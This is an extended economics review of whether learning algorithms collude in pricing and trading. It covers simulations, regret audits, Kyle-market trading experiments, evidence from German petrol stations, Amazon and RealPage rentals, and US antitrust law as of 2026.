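More exploration removes the problem, but it may take a great deal. If ε is the share of rounds in which a program picks at random, an approximation that treats learning as continuous, with both programs starting from the same estimates, guarantees that they end up keeping the money when

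ε ≥ 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

For g = 1.8, this means picking at random two-thirds of the time. With less exploration, the outcome depends on the starting estimates.

*The Illusion of Collusion* seems to contradict this, because its randomised learners include one that explores at a constant rate. A likely explanation is that standard bandit algorithms weigh all past trials of an action equally, while Q-learning with a fixed learning rate gives more weight to recent ones. It is also unclear how much coupling matters in the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues, where programs without memory usually priced near the Nash level. Such programs reached high prices when their starting estimates were far too high, and Banchio and Mantegazza's simulated programs also started with such estimates.

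The remedy is for a program to also update its estimates for the actions it didn't take. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) simulated sellers whose programs learned to charge supracompetitive prices when they updated only their estimate for the price they had just charged. Prices fell when the programs also updated their estimates for every other price, using what each would have earned against the rival's price in that round. In the pool game, if both programs had just kept their money, each would record $1.80 for contributing and $2 for keeping, so the outdated estimate of $3.60 could not last long. Banchio and Mantegazza prove more generally that coupling disappears when a program updates all its estimates at the same speed.

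To make these updates, a program needs information about how much it would have sold at a different price if its rival's price had stayed the same. The sellers with fitted lines lack the same information. The organiser of a market can sometimes supply it. Banchio and Mantegazza show that an auction platform can remove the coupling by giving bidders enough feedback about the bids they didn't make.

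### Auditing sellers by regret

A regulator could ask the same question after the fact. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose to audit each seller's regret, which is how much more it would have earned under a different pricing rule, given the buyers and rivals' prices that it actually faced. Their preferred version, calibrated regret, considers every rule that replaces one price with another, such as "whenever you charged 4, charge 3.50 instead". If pₜ is the price in round t, c the unit cost, xₜ(p) the amount the seller would have sold at price p in that round, and σ the replacement rule, then over T rounds

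calibrated regret = the largest value, over all rules σ, of (1/T) × Σ [(σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ)]

In the invented market, each seller's regret per round is zero when sellers charge the Nash price, 0.5 when they charge 4 and about 3.1 when they charge the monopoly price. If every seller's calibrated regret shrinks towards zero, prices approach an equilibrium of the single-round game, which Hartline and colleagues treat as competitive.

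A simpler measure, external regret, compares the seller's record only with the best single price, so it misses some collusion by sellers with private information. In an example from the same paper, the competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Both sellers charge 0.66, except that one can recognise buyers who would never pay more than 0.50 and offers them 0.30. No single price would have earned that seller more, because it would lose the benefit of charging the two groups differently. Calibrated regret detects the collusion, because the seller would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

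The audit doesn't need to settle whether algorithms punish each other, because a seller has high regret whether it overprices by mistake or refrains from undercutting to avoid a price war. Regulators examine what the algorithm did in the market, so they don't need to read its source code, which reveals little about a neural network, or test it in a simulation, where it might behave better than it does in practice.

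But a seller that anticipates its rivals' reactions may be acting sensibly, and the audit still counts the money it passed up as regret. Hartline and colleagues quote a 1988 opinion in which Judge Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. They reply, in effect, that algorithms with low calibrated regret already exist, so the standard places little burden on firms.

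A regulator also has to estimate what a seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. In the 2024 proposal, the seller's algorithm gives every price some chance of being chosen, and records those chances along with the price drawn and the resulting sales. The regulator gives more weight to rarer prices, so that a sale at a price with a 2% chance counts 50 times. Some randomness costs the seller little, but the estimates are very noisy. With 15 possible prices, each charged at least 1% of the time, the regulator would need about 17 billion rounds by the paper's formula to reduce the margin of error to 5% of the highest price at 95% confidence. A follow-up by Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drops the requirement that every price have some chance. The regulator instead judges the seller by the highest regret consistent with the seller's data.

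A more basic gap in the audit is that the regulator usually can't observe costs. Hartline and colleagues use whichever cost, within a plausible range, makes the seller's regret lowest. In the invented market, 4 would be the most profitable price for a seller with a unit cost of 1 whose rival also charged 4. The sellers there have no costs, but at a price of 4 they would pass the audit unless the regulator could rule out a cost of 1. To catch them at the monopoly price, it would have to rule out a cost of 2.50. The same calculation for the Q-learning programs that settled at a price of 1.775 gives a cost of about 1.35, though their true cost was 1.

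The 2025 follow-up confirms that algorithms can pass the audit by behaving as if their costs were higher. A seller misled by its own data may also pass, because its high, steady price looks like that of an honest seller with higher costs. Hartline and colleagues accept that the audit can miss such sellers, as well as those who ignore information that would have led them to charge less. They argue that regulators face the same difficulty with human sellers. As a partial fix, they suggest that when a platform's sellers enter their costs into the pricing software, the software could log those costs for the audit.

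### High prices without threats

Prices can be high even in a market where one seller has no regret. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) consider a seller who adopts a learning algorithm with low regret, followed by a rival who chooses its own pricing policy with that algorithm in mind. They prove that near-monopoly prices result as long as the rival earns at least what it would by pricing at random. The rival can draw its prices from a fixed distribution, which rules out threats because those prices don't depend on what the learner charges.

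The invented market shows the effect on a small scale. Suppose the rival fixes its price at 3.57, a little above the Nash price of 3.33. A learner with low regret will settle on its best response, which is 3.39. The rival now earns 22.3 a round instead of 22.2, and the learner earns 23.0. Both prices rise and both sellers gain, although the learner does exactly what a competitive seller should. The theorem of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues shows that the effect can be far larger.

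An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), presents the result as a challenge to the standard view in economics that collusion requires a threat and that high prices without one are failures to optimise. The rival in this case has picked a profitable policy, given that the learner will respond to whatever it does, so it hasn't failed to optimise. The paper even finds pairs of policies that contain no threats and where neither seller would gain by switching to another policy.

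The audit's guarantee of competitive prices holds only if every seller has low calibrated regret, so this result doesn't contradict it. In the small example, the learner meets that condition but the rival doesn't. With the learner's price held at 3.39, the rival could have earned about 0.1 more per round by charging 3.35. A regulator that audited both sellers would therefore catch the rival, provided it knew the rival's costs well enough. If it audited only the learner, it would find nothing wrong, even though buyers were overpaying.

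*Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) responds that regulators may struggle to tell a seller who manipulates the market in this way from one who set a price naively and never tried to improve it. It concludes that keeping prices competitive requires regulating both, but concedes that this may be difficult in practice. Roth, one of the researchers behind the original result, told Quanta Magazine that he had no answer for regulators. He pointed out that a seller can have regret just by being bad at pricing, which historically has not been illegal.

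## Do colluding traders make prices less informative?

Unlike the sellers in the previous sections, who set their own prices, traders in a financial market choose only how much to buy or sell, and the price responds to their combined orders. People who know something about an asset reveal part of it when they trade, which is how the price comes to reflect what the asset is worth. If well-informed traders all place smaller orders, they can earn more, but the price then reflects less of what they know. In simulations, learning programs have come to do this without being told to cooperate.

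### The Kyle market

Economists often study this problem with a model that Albert Kyle published in 1985. Informed traders know what the asset will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A market maker takes the other side of the trades and sets the price after seeing only the total of all orders. Heavy buying may come from informed traders who know the asset is worth more or from noise traders, so the market maker raises the price only part of the way to the asset's true value. Informed traders profit from the remaining gap, but each extra unit they buy raises the price they pay for all the others.

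Tran and Yu, who audited Q-learning sellers, also studied a Kyle market with two informed traders. Let v be the asset's value, measured from its average, and u the noise traders' total order, both with a variance of 1. If each informed trader orders β units per unit of value, their combined intensity is B = 2β and the total order flow is

y = Bv + u

The market maker sets the price, also measured from the average, at p = λy. A trader who orders x earns (v − p)x.

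If one trader orders βv, the other maximises its own profit by ordering (1 − λβ)v/(2λ). At the Nash outcome both traders do this, so β = 1/(3λ). To best estimate the value from the order flow, the market maker sets λ = B/(B² + 1), where B = 2β. These conditions give B = √2, so each trader orders about 0.71 units per unit of value, and λ is about 0.47. If the traders instead maximised their joint profit at that λ, each would order about 0.53 units per unit of value.

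The order flow explains B²/(B² + 1) of the variance in the asset's value, because B² of the order flow's variance comes from that value and 1 comes from noise.

| Trader 1's order per unit of value | Trader 2's order per unit of value | Trader 1's profit | Trader 2's profit | Share of variation revealed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 67% |
| 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.265 | 0.265 | 53% |
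| 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.298 | 0.199 | 64% |

The cartel in the second row earns an eighth more than the Nash traders. As in the pricing game, either member can earn even more by cheating, which here means placing a larger order (last row).

A cartel of informed traders keeps the price too close to its average, whether the news is good or bad, whereas a cartel of sellers pushes the price up. When the asset is worth 1 more than its average value, the price rises by 0.67 on average at the Nash outcome but by only 0.50 under the traders' cartel.

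These figures assume that the market maker keeps using the Nash value of λ, as Tran and Yu do for their benchmark. The cartel's extra profit then comes at the market maker's expense. A market maker who noticed the cartel would adjust λ to 0.50. Each member would then order 0.50, the order flow would reveal 50% of the variation, and the noise traders would bear the cost. A single informed trader would also reveal 50%, so the cartel removes all the information that competition from a second trader had added to the price.

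### The trading experiment

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) let Q-learning programs play the informed traders, whom they call speculators. They also added investors who buy when the price is below its long-run average and sell when it is above, without trying to learn about the asset's value from the price. These information-insensitive investors could be pension funds hedging a risk or individuals trading on price charts. The market maker tries to keep the price close to the asset's value but also to avoid holding a large position. When there are many information-insensitive investors, avoiding a large position matters more to the market maker, so the price depends mostly on how far it must move for these investors to absorb the orders.

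Each program saw the asset's current value, its previous value and its previous price, and chose among 15 order sizes. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and trained the programs until their strategies had stayed the same for a million periods. In their March 2025 draft, two speculators in a market with little noise reached an average profit index of about 0.75, or profits about 10% above the Nash level. Even a perfect cartel in this market would earn only about an eighth more than Nash traders.

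The economists tracked three measures of market quality. Informativeness was the variance of the speculators' total order divided by the variance of the noise traders' order. Mispricing was the gap between the asset's value and the average price at that value. Liquidity was the size of the noise order that would force the market maker to take on one more unit. They report that collusion made all three worse, and they show the effects in charts. The model's price rule also makes it possible to calculate roughly how large the effects should be, if the speculators' orders grow in proportion to the value. For the low-noise market, a profit index of 0.75 puts their orders halfway between the Nash and cartel levels:

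| | Nash | Profit index of 0.75 | Cartel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informativeness, relative to Nash | 100% | 77% | 56% |
| Liquidity, relative to Nash | 100% | 70% | 50% |
| Mispricing when the value is 1 above average | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The fall in informativeness overstates how much information is lost. In this market the noise traders' order has a standard deviation of 0.1, while the speculators' combined order has one of about 300. Anyone who knew how the speculators traded could therefore work out the asset's value almost perfectly from the order flow, with or without collusion. Collusion hurts people who take the price at face value, because it moves the price further from the asset's value. Dou and colleagues also ran a high-noise market, where the noise has a standard deviation of 100. By the same calculation, the order flow there would reveal 91% of the variation in the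 asset's value at the Nash outcome and 85% under a full cartel. The loss of information is larger in the Kyle market above, where informed traders and noise traders place orders of similar size.

In both versions, each speculator earned about 54 per period, compared with roughly 49 at the Nash outcome. With little noise, nearly all of the speculators' profit came from the information-insensitive investors. With a lot of noise, those investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. The price rule implies that the noise traders would have lost the same 20 to competing speculators, so the information-insensitive investors still bore the added losses from collusion.

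### Punishing rivals through the price

Speculators cannot see each other's orders, so they can respond to a rival who trades too much only through the effect on the price. Under a price-trigger strategy, each speculator holds back as long as the price stays within the range that restraint would normally produce. If the price moves outside that range, they all trade aggressively for a while, which lowers their profits. This threat deters cheating because a larger order makes the punishment more likely. A burst of noise trading can also trigger the punishment, so it sometimes happens when nobody has cheated.

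This works only if speculators can infer enough about each other's trades from the price. In the Kyle market above, when the asset is worth 1 more than average, a cartel member who cheats adds about 0.27 to an order flow whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. A trigger that goes off in 5% of periods when nobody cheats would go off in only 8% of periods when a member does. If the standard deviation of the noise fell to 0.1 and the orders stayed the same size, the trigger would catch 84% of cheats.

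But in Kyle's market, informed traders shrink their orders in proportion when there is less noise to hide them, so cheating remains as hard to detect as before. The information-insensitive investors make cheating easier to detect because they absorb large orders without inferring anything from them, which lets speculators place orders much larger than the noise. Dou and colleagues prove that price-trigger collusion needs both little noise and enough of these investors. This form of collusion can therefore hide only a limited amount of information, because speculators cannot detect and punish cheating once the price stops revealing their trades.

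When noise was low, the trained programs behaved much as the theory predicts. Dou and colleagues moved the price by adding an unexpected noise order. When the addition was only 0.25% of a speculator's usual order, the programs did not react. Additions of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all made them trade more aggressively in the next period, by about the same amount. The economists also forced one program to trade more aggressively for a single period. It gained at its rival's expense, but both then traded aggressively and earned less than usual. Giving the programs a higher discount factor raised the profit index, as it should if the prospect of later losses keeps orders small.

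In another test, the programs could no longer see the previous price, and the profit index dropped to zero. This result supports the price-trigger explanation, but hiding the price also makes competitive play easier to learn, as removing memory from the pricing programs does.

The programs learn this strategy by trial and error, without reasoning about cheating. During the early period of random trading, aggressive orders look best. As exploration fades, both programs trade aggressively, the price moves a long way, and they learn that profits are low in this situation. Trading aggressively after a modest price move leads back to it, so their estimate for doing that falls too. They rarely place cautious orders, so the estimates for those orders barely change and eventually become the highest. Both programs then switch to cautious orders and earn enough to keep placing them. After a large price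 move, aggressive trading still looks best, and this serves as the punishment. The switch to caution thus depends partly on outdated estimates, like those that led Banchio and Mantegazza's programs back to contributing to the shared pool.

Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not an exact equilibrium. Their tests suggest that no small change of strategy would be profitable, but a speculator might still profit from a longer plan, as most of the pricing programs could in the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso.

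### Giving up on aggressive orders after bad luck

With a lot of noise, the programs still earned more than the Nash profit, but they did not punish deviations. When one program traded more aggressively for a period, the other carried on as before, and changing the discount factor made almost no difference. Dou and colleagues attribute the high profits to over-pruning bias, a tendency to abandon aggressive orders after a few bad results.

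The third row of the first table illustrates the bias. Suppose the asset is worth 1 more than average and the rival orders 0.53. An order of 0.80 earns 0.298 on average, and an order of 0.53 earns 0.265. If the noise traders happen to buy one unit, the price rises by 0.47. The larger order then loses about 0.08, while the smaller one would still have made about 0.02. A program that uses only current profit and gives the latest result a weight of 10% would lower its estimate for the larger order from 0.298 to 0.261, which is below 0.265, so it would switch to the smaller order.

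Bad luck can distort a program's estimates for longer than good luck does. The program keeps placing an order that it overrates, so further results correct the estimate, but it rarely places an order that it underrates. Small orders can be unlucky too, but in this example noise changes their profit only two-thirds as much as it changes the profit on larger orders. Over time the program comes to trade as if it disliked risk, although its only target is average profit.

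The bias depends on the learning rate, which is how much weight the program gives to recent results. In the high-noise market, the profit index was 0.2 or less at the lowest learning rate and 0.8 or more at the highest. A program with a low learning rate averages over many periods, so one bad trade affects it less.

Tran and Yu found the same bias in a Kyle market without information-insensitive investors. Their Q-learners closed 86% of the gap between the Nash and cartel orders, and at that level of trading the order flow reveals only about 55% of the variation in value. When they forced one trader to order more, its rival did not react, and the trader gained 23% of a period's Nash profit. A program that maximized only current-period profit, and so could not be deterred by future punishment, traded even less than a cartel member would. The restraint disappeared when the programs also updated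 their estimates for orders they had not placed. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found the same remedy for pricing programs. With much less noise, the rival did respond to the forced larger order, but too weakly to make it unprofitable.

This is consistent with the price-trigger result, because Dou and colleagues' theory rules out price-trigger strategies in a market like Tran and Yu's. Dou and colleagues ran their own version with few information-insensitive investors and also found only over-pruning. But under their settings, the market maker's estimate of the asset's value gets less than half a percent of the weight in the price, so Tran and Yu's experiment is the better test of Kyle's original market.

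Whether traders with this bias are colluding depends on the definition. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues themselves deny any "agreement, communication, or intent". They define collusion by behaviour, as traders earning more than the Nash profit when each could gain in the short term by deviating in a way that hurts the others. Traders with the bias meet this definition but would fail Calvano and colleagues' stricter test for sellers, which requires a reward-punishment scheme. Brown's objection is strong for over-pruning and weaker for price triggers, where the programs do respond to each other.

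Brown is also right that informed traders ordinarily hold back, since a lone trader in Kyle's market hides half of what it knows. But holding back makes the price less informative whether or not we call it collusion. When competition should reveal 67% of the variation in an asset's value and the traders reveal 55%, everyone who relies on the price knows less than they could.

### Programs that plan a bubble

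The programs described so far react to the last period. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a paper for a European Central Bank forum, summarises a later study by the same three economists in which programs could also anticipate how their trades would affect later prices. That study's market includes investors who buy because the price has been rising and sell because it has been falling.

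Suppose an asset's value rises from 100 to 105. Speculators who know this could buy until the price reaches 105 and stop. If they instead keep buying together, they can attract trend-followers who push the price to 110, and then sell to them before it falls back. Goldstein reports that the planning programs learned to coordinate on this kind of price path without communicating. They amplified a real change in value, then unwound their positions as the price returned to the asset's value. Whereas the restrained traders in the earlier study make the price move too little, these programs make it move too far, so people who rely on it temporarily overestimate the change in value.

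Coordinating on a bubble is harder than coordinating on restraint. Dou (2026) names two obstacles in the abstract of *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*. Once a large bubble has formed, the speculators no longer have an incentive to stick to the plan, because each wants to exit before the others. If no large bubble forms, they have little means of punishing a speculator who didn't follow the plan. The programs overcame both obstacles with a more elaborate version of the price-trigger strategy, and they settled on creating bubbles when trend-following was strong. They could also profit from negative bubbles by driving the price below the asset's value and buying back. Neither Goldstein's paper nor the abstract gives the size of the bubbles or profits, so for now the study is evidence that planning programs can find such a strategy, but not that it would do much damage.

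### From simulated to real markets

All of this evidence comes from simulations. The effect is hard to look for in real markets because, as Goldstein points out, researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. He argues that experiments on algorithms are still quite credible, because programs, unlike people, do not react to being in a laboratory. That answers one objection to laboratory experiments, but a more serious one is that a program will behave the same way in a real market only if it has the same experience there. The results depend heavily on that experience. Goldstein reports that the programs colluded when noise was low and when it was high, but not in between.

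Another difficulty is the amount of training, since the sessions lasted between about 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one period a second, around the clock, a session would take between about eight months and 1,600 years. High-frequency traders act much faster, but in the experiment the asset's true value becomes known at the end of every period, which gives the programs unusually clear feedback. In a workshop discussion of the paper, also titled *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Yang asked whether trading firms would train their programs offline for so long, and whether they would have enough observations when market conditions keep changing.

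Yang considered the programs' apparent risk aversion fairly robust. He cited other simulations in which Q-learning market makers failed to undercut each other and Q-learning speculators attacked a currency less often.

The speculators in the main experiments also used identical algorithms. When Dou and colleagues gave the two programs different learning rates, profits stayed well above the Nash level in most cases. In the high-noise market, though, a speculator whose rival used a crude program had a strong incentive to switch to a more accurate one. If both switched, most of the extra profit disappeared. Competition between trading firms might therefore eliminate over-pruning without help from regulators.

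Dou and colleagues doubt that the incentive to upgrade would end the collusion. When they let the programs learn which learning rate to use as well as how to trade, both programs could settle on crude learning, even though either could have gained by upgrading alone. But the programs could choose only between better and worse versions of Q-learning. A firm that entered the market with a different method, such as one that updates its estimates for orders it did not place, would have no reason to limit its trading as the colluding programs do.

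## Have pricing algorithms raised prices in real markets?

Economists can study shops and landlords more easily than trading firms because many sellers post their prices publicly. Lee (2026) writes in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that there is substantial evidence that pricing software raises prices in practice. Prices rose in several markets, but it is much less clear that any software learned to collude. Some programs followed fixed rules that people had chosen, and in one case competing sellers shared a supplier.

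### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol is the real market that most resembles the simulations. Since 2013, stations have had to report each price change to a public authority in real time, so a rival's software can detect a price cut almost at once. Pricing software became widely available to stations in 2017, and its developers said it used machine learning. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, examined the prices of every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018.

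Nobody publishes a list of stations that use the software, so the economists inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour. For each station, they found the week of the sharpest change in each of three measures: how often it changed its price each day, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these sharp changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations met this test, mostly in mid-2017. Two of the economists, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe a later version of the analysis in an article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. It uses four markers, including responses to crude oil prices and local weather, and counts about 20% of stations as adopters.

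Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, for example in how well they are managed, so Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. They assumed that head offices subsidise the software for reasons unrelated to any one station. This helps, but a brand that changed its whole pricing policy in 2017 could produce much the same pattern in the data as one that adopted the software.

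In the 2021 version, adoption raised a station's margin over the wholesale price by 0.8 cents a litre on average, or about 9%. The later version puts the increase at about 15%. The effect depended on the competition:

| Market (2021 version) | Change in margin |
| --- | --- |
| Adopter with no competitor in its postcode | No significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | Up 3.2 cents a litre, about 38% |

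The version that Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) published under the same title finds the same pattern in markets with three stations, where margins rise only if all three adopt the software. Better forecasts of demand or wholesale prices cannot easily explain this, because they should also help stations with no competitor. The software even seems to have lowered the highest prices those stations charged.

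Margins in the two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations adopted pricing algorithms. The stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but their responses to price rises showed no comparable change. Assad and colleagues take this as a sign that the algorithms gradually learned that undercutting would not be profitable.

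The delay is weaker evidence than it looks. The simulated Q-learners would need far more than a year of hourly price changes to learn. The German software may learn faster, and Clark and Ershov note that developers first train it on past data. But margins could have risen late because a vendor updated its product. Most stations adopted the software in mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, so the rise covers only about six months for a typical pair.

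A fixed rule to match any price cut could also explain the faster responses, without the program having learned anything. The economists also couldn't see which software each station used. Harrington (2024) notes that stations in Germany widely adopted software from one vendor, a2i Systems, so some rivals may have been running the same program. The economists' study is good evidence that competition weakened when all the stations in a small market adopted software, but it can't show whether the programs learned to collude, followed matching rules or shared a supplier.

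### Online retailers that reprice at different speeds

Fixed rules can raise prices considerably. For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2019), Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy medicines at the five largest online retailers in that category. Two retailers could change their prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly. The fastest retailers responded quickly when slower ones changed their prices. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

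To see how speed can raise prices, take the earlier invented market, in which sellers have no costs and each sells 10 − 2 × own price + 1 × rival's price. Suppose a fast seller's program always charges 0.20 less than the slow seller. Whenever the slow seller cuts its price by 1, the fast seller's price also drops by 1, so the slow seller gains 1 unit of sales instead of 2. At a price of p, the slow seller sells

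10 − 2p + (p − 0.20) = 9.80 − p

The slow seller's most profitable price is therefore 4.90, and the fast seller charges 4.70. Both prices are above the Nash price of 3.33. The slow seller earns 24.0 a round and the fast one 25.9, compared with 22.2 each at the Nash price. The fast seller's rule gives the slow seller little to gain from a price cut, even though the fast seller looks like the more aggressive competitor because it is always cheaper. In a Brookings article, *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?*, Brown and MacKay give a similar example, in which a rule of undercutting by $3 raises prices from $15 to $20 for one seller and $17 for the other.

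The effect is smaller if the fast seller picks its most profitable response each time, as the learner did in the earlier example of high prices without threats. Neither seller is colluding in the usual sense or punishing the other for leaving an agreed price.

Brown and MacKay fitted their model to the retailers' average prices and market shares, then compared it with a simulated market where all five retailers set prices at the same time. They estimated that the differences in pricing speed raised prices by 5% and profits by 10%. These estimates depend on the model, since nobody observed the same retailers without their software, and the retailers may charge different prices for other reasons. The study offers no evidence of learned collusion, but it shows that a regulator who looked only for collusion could miss a real cause of high prices.

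### Price resets on Amazon

Many sellers on Amazon use simple repricing tools that track their rivals' prices, which can produce strange results. Brown and MacKay mention two sellers of the same book. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each full round of updates multiplied the price by about 1.27, and the book's price reached nearly $24 million.

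More often, the tools undercut competitors. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff found that sellers who started using a repricing tool cut their prices by about 17%, and that market prices fell by about 10%. Repricing companies developed resetting strategies to keep undercutting from driving prices down to cost. For example, a tool might undercut a rival cent by cent from $20 to $15, then raise its price back to $20. A rival's tool that is programmed to charge slightly less than the cheapest competitor then raises its price too.

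When a seller adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4%. If this rise and the 9.7% fall applied to the same product, they would roughly cancel out (0.903 × 1.114 ≈ 1.006). But the estimates cover different sets of products, so we can't tell from them whether buyers ended up paying more than before the tools arrived. Musolff's model suggests that the average price over a cycle would be the monopoly price and that resetting could spread, but price cycles were still rare in the data.

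Musolff classes this as tacit collusion, and the programs do help sellers avoid a price war. But people at the repricing companies, rather than the programs, learned what undercutting did to prices and designed a rule to prevent it. However, *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) found evidence that prices on Amazon might be lower when algorithms choose both prices and advertising bids.

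### Landlords who share a supplier

American landlords use software that recommends rents, much of it from a company called RealPage. Competing landlords may get their prices from the same program, which has drawn on data they do not publish. A single supplier could recommend the rents that maximise its customers' joint profit, so collusion would not require separate programs to learn how to respond to each other.

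Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tested this with rents and occupancy rates from 50 metropolitan areas between 2005 and 2019. They relied on surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies used the software. About a quarter of the buildings were using it by the end of 2019.

The main alternative explanation is that the software just follows demand more closely than a person would. The two explanations make different predictions:

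| | Users' rent, compared with non-users | Users' occupancy, compared with non-users | As more neighbours adopt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closer pricing, in a recession | Lower | Higher | Users' rent and occupancy both fall |
| Closer pricing, in a recovery | Higher | Lower | Users' rent and occupancy both rise |
| Coordination | Same or higher | Lower | Users' rent rises, occupancy falls |

During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings that used the software charged less than similar buildings nearby and filled more of their apartments. In the recovery, they charged more and filled fewer. The recession result is strong evidence that the software adjusts rents to demand, because coordination alone would not lower them.

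However, users also charged higher rents and had lower occupancy in neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same software. Pricing that tracks the market more closely can't produce this combination on its own. Neighbouring buildings' use of a competing product had no significant effect. Calder-Wang and Kim don't treat the pattern as conclusive, because costs might also be higher in neighbourhoods where the software is popular.

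To get around this, they estimated how renters in ten cities choose between apartments. They then calculated the markup each building would charge if it maximised its own profit, and the markup it would charge if all users of the same software maximised their joint profit. Subtracting each markup from the rent gives two estimates of the building's cost. If an assumption is correct, the estimated cost should not depend on things that affect only the markup, such as how closely nearby buildings resemble it. Before RealPage bought its main competitor in 2017, the joint-profit assumption did better on this test for users of each of the two major products. They found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different products, and after the purchase the test could not distinguish between the two assumptions for the merged company.

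The paper estimates that coordination raised rent by $25 a month for about 4.2 million apartments. It gives the total as about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month across 4.2 million apartments comes to $1.26 billion. In slides presented six days later, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated the increase at $53 a month. Average rent in the ten cities was $1,431, so the two estimates are roughly 2% and 4% of rent. The size of the effect therefore seems much less certain than its direction.

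An older estimate, from the White House Council of Economic Advisers in December 2024, put the cost higher, at $70 a month, as the National Low Income Housing Coalition reported in *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. The estimate is not independent of Calder-Wang and Kim's work, because the council's appendix, CEA (2024), takes its key numbers from an earlier version of their paper. In that version, a building loses about 4.8% of its demand if it alone raises rent by 1%, but only 1.9% if all rents rise together. The council placed each market between those two values according to how many apartments used the software. It calculated what coordination would cost but did not test whether coordination happened.

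An article on the business site PYMNTS argues that the effect may be small because apartment buildings are nearly full. If one building raises its rent, neighbouring buildings have few empty apartments for the tenants who leave, so those buildings gain little from the increase. Coordination is then worth less to landlords than to sellers with plenty of stock.

Sharing data could also change rents without collusion. Landlords who pool information may each estimate demand better and set a different rent, while still maximising only their own profit. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model to separate this effect from collusion. The earlier test by Calder-Wang and Kim compares prices with those that joint profit maximisation would produce. Calder-Wang and Kim stress that the test is not forensic evidence of price fixing. They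 had no access to the software and do not claim to know how the coordination came about.

### The data that would settle the question

None of these economists could see what the software was set to maximise or what effect its estimates implied a price cut would have. High prices at two petrol stations could look the same from outside whether the programs had misjudged demand, learned that a cut would start a price war, or followed a vendor's price-matching rule.

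To test whether pricing programs had learned to collude, researchers would need the software's objective and settings, a record of its internal estimates from installation onwards, and the name of each rival's vendor. They would also need a vendor to cut prices at randomly chosen stations, some for a day and some for several months, and record how rivals' programs responded and whether the cuts were profitable. The longer cuts matter because most of the simulated Q-learners made a brief price cut unprofitable but could still be exploited by a longer plan. If the estimates came to predict retaliation only after the rivals had interacted, and the retaliation made even long price cuts unprofitable, that would be strong evidence of learned collusion.

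### The law in late 2026

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits price fixing only when firms have an agreement. Sethi gives two reasons for this requirement. First, competitors may charge similar prices because they face similar costs, so similar prices alone are weak evidence of collusion. Second, even if a court knew that firms were tacitly colluding, it could hardly order them to ignore each other's public prices without setting prices itself or hiding prices from buyers.

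Sethi argues that neither reason applies to algorithms, because experts can test the software and a court can prohibit a particular feature without dictating a price. On this view, choosing a collusive algorithm that could have been avoided can count as a tacit agreement. Sethi proposes that courts could inspect the code of programs that follow fixed rules, run learning programs in a simulation to see whether they develop a reward-punishment scheme, and check whether the average price charged by a shared program's users rises as more firms adopt it.

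The argument about remedies is convincing, but proof looks harder than Sethi suggests. The two audits described earlier reached different answers even with full access to simulated Q-learners. The proposed test for shared software resembles the neighbourhood comparison that Calder-Wang and Kim considered inconclusive on its own.

Courts have been cautious. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a case about hotels, the Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2025 that competitors do not form an agreement merely by subscribing to the same price-recommendation service, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), the court in private lawsuits against RealPage acknowledged coordination on prices but declined to treat it as automatically illegal, because the landlords had joined at different times, had not communicated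 directly and had not handed all their decisions to the software. The court instead applied the rule of reason, which requires it to weigh the effects on competition.

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and reached a proposed settlement with the company in November 2025. The terms require RealPage to stop using competitors' non-public data when its software is running, and to remove features that limit rent decreases. The settlement still needed court approval in March 2026, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. The data restrictions would not stop separate programs from learning to collude from public prices, as the German petrol software might have done.

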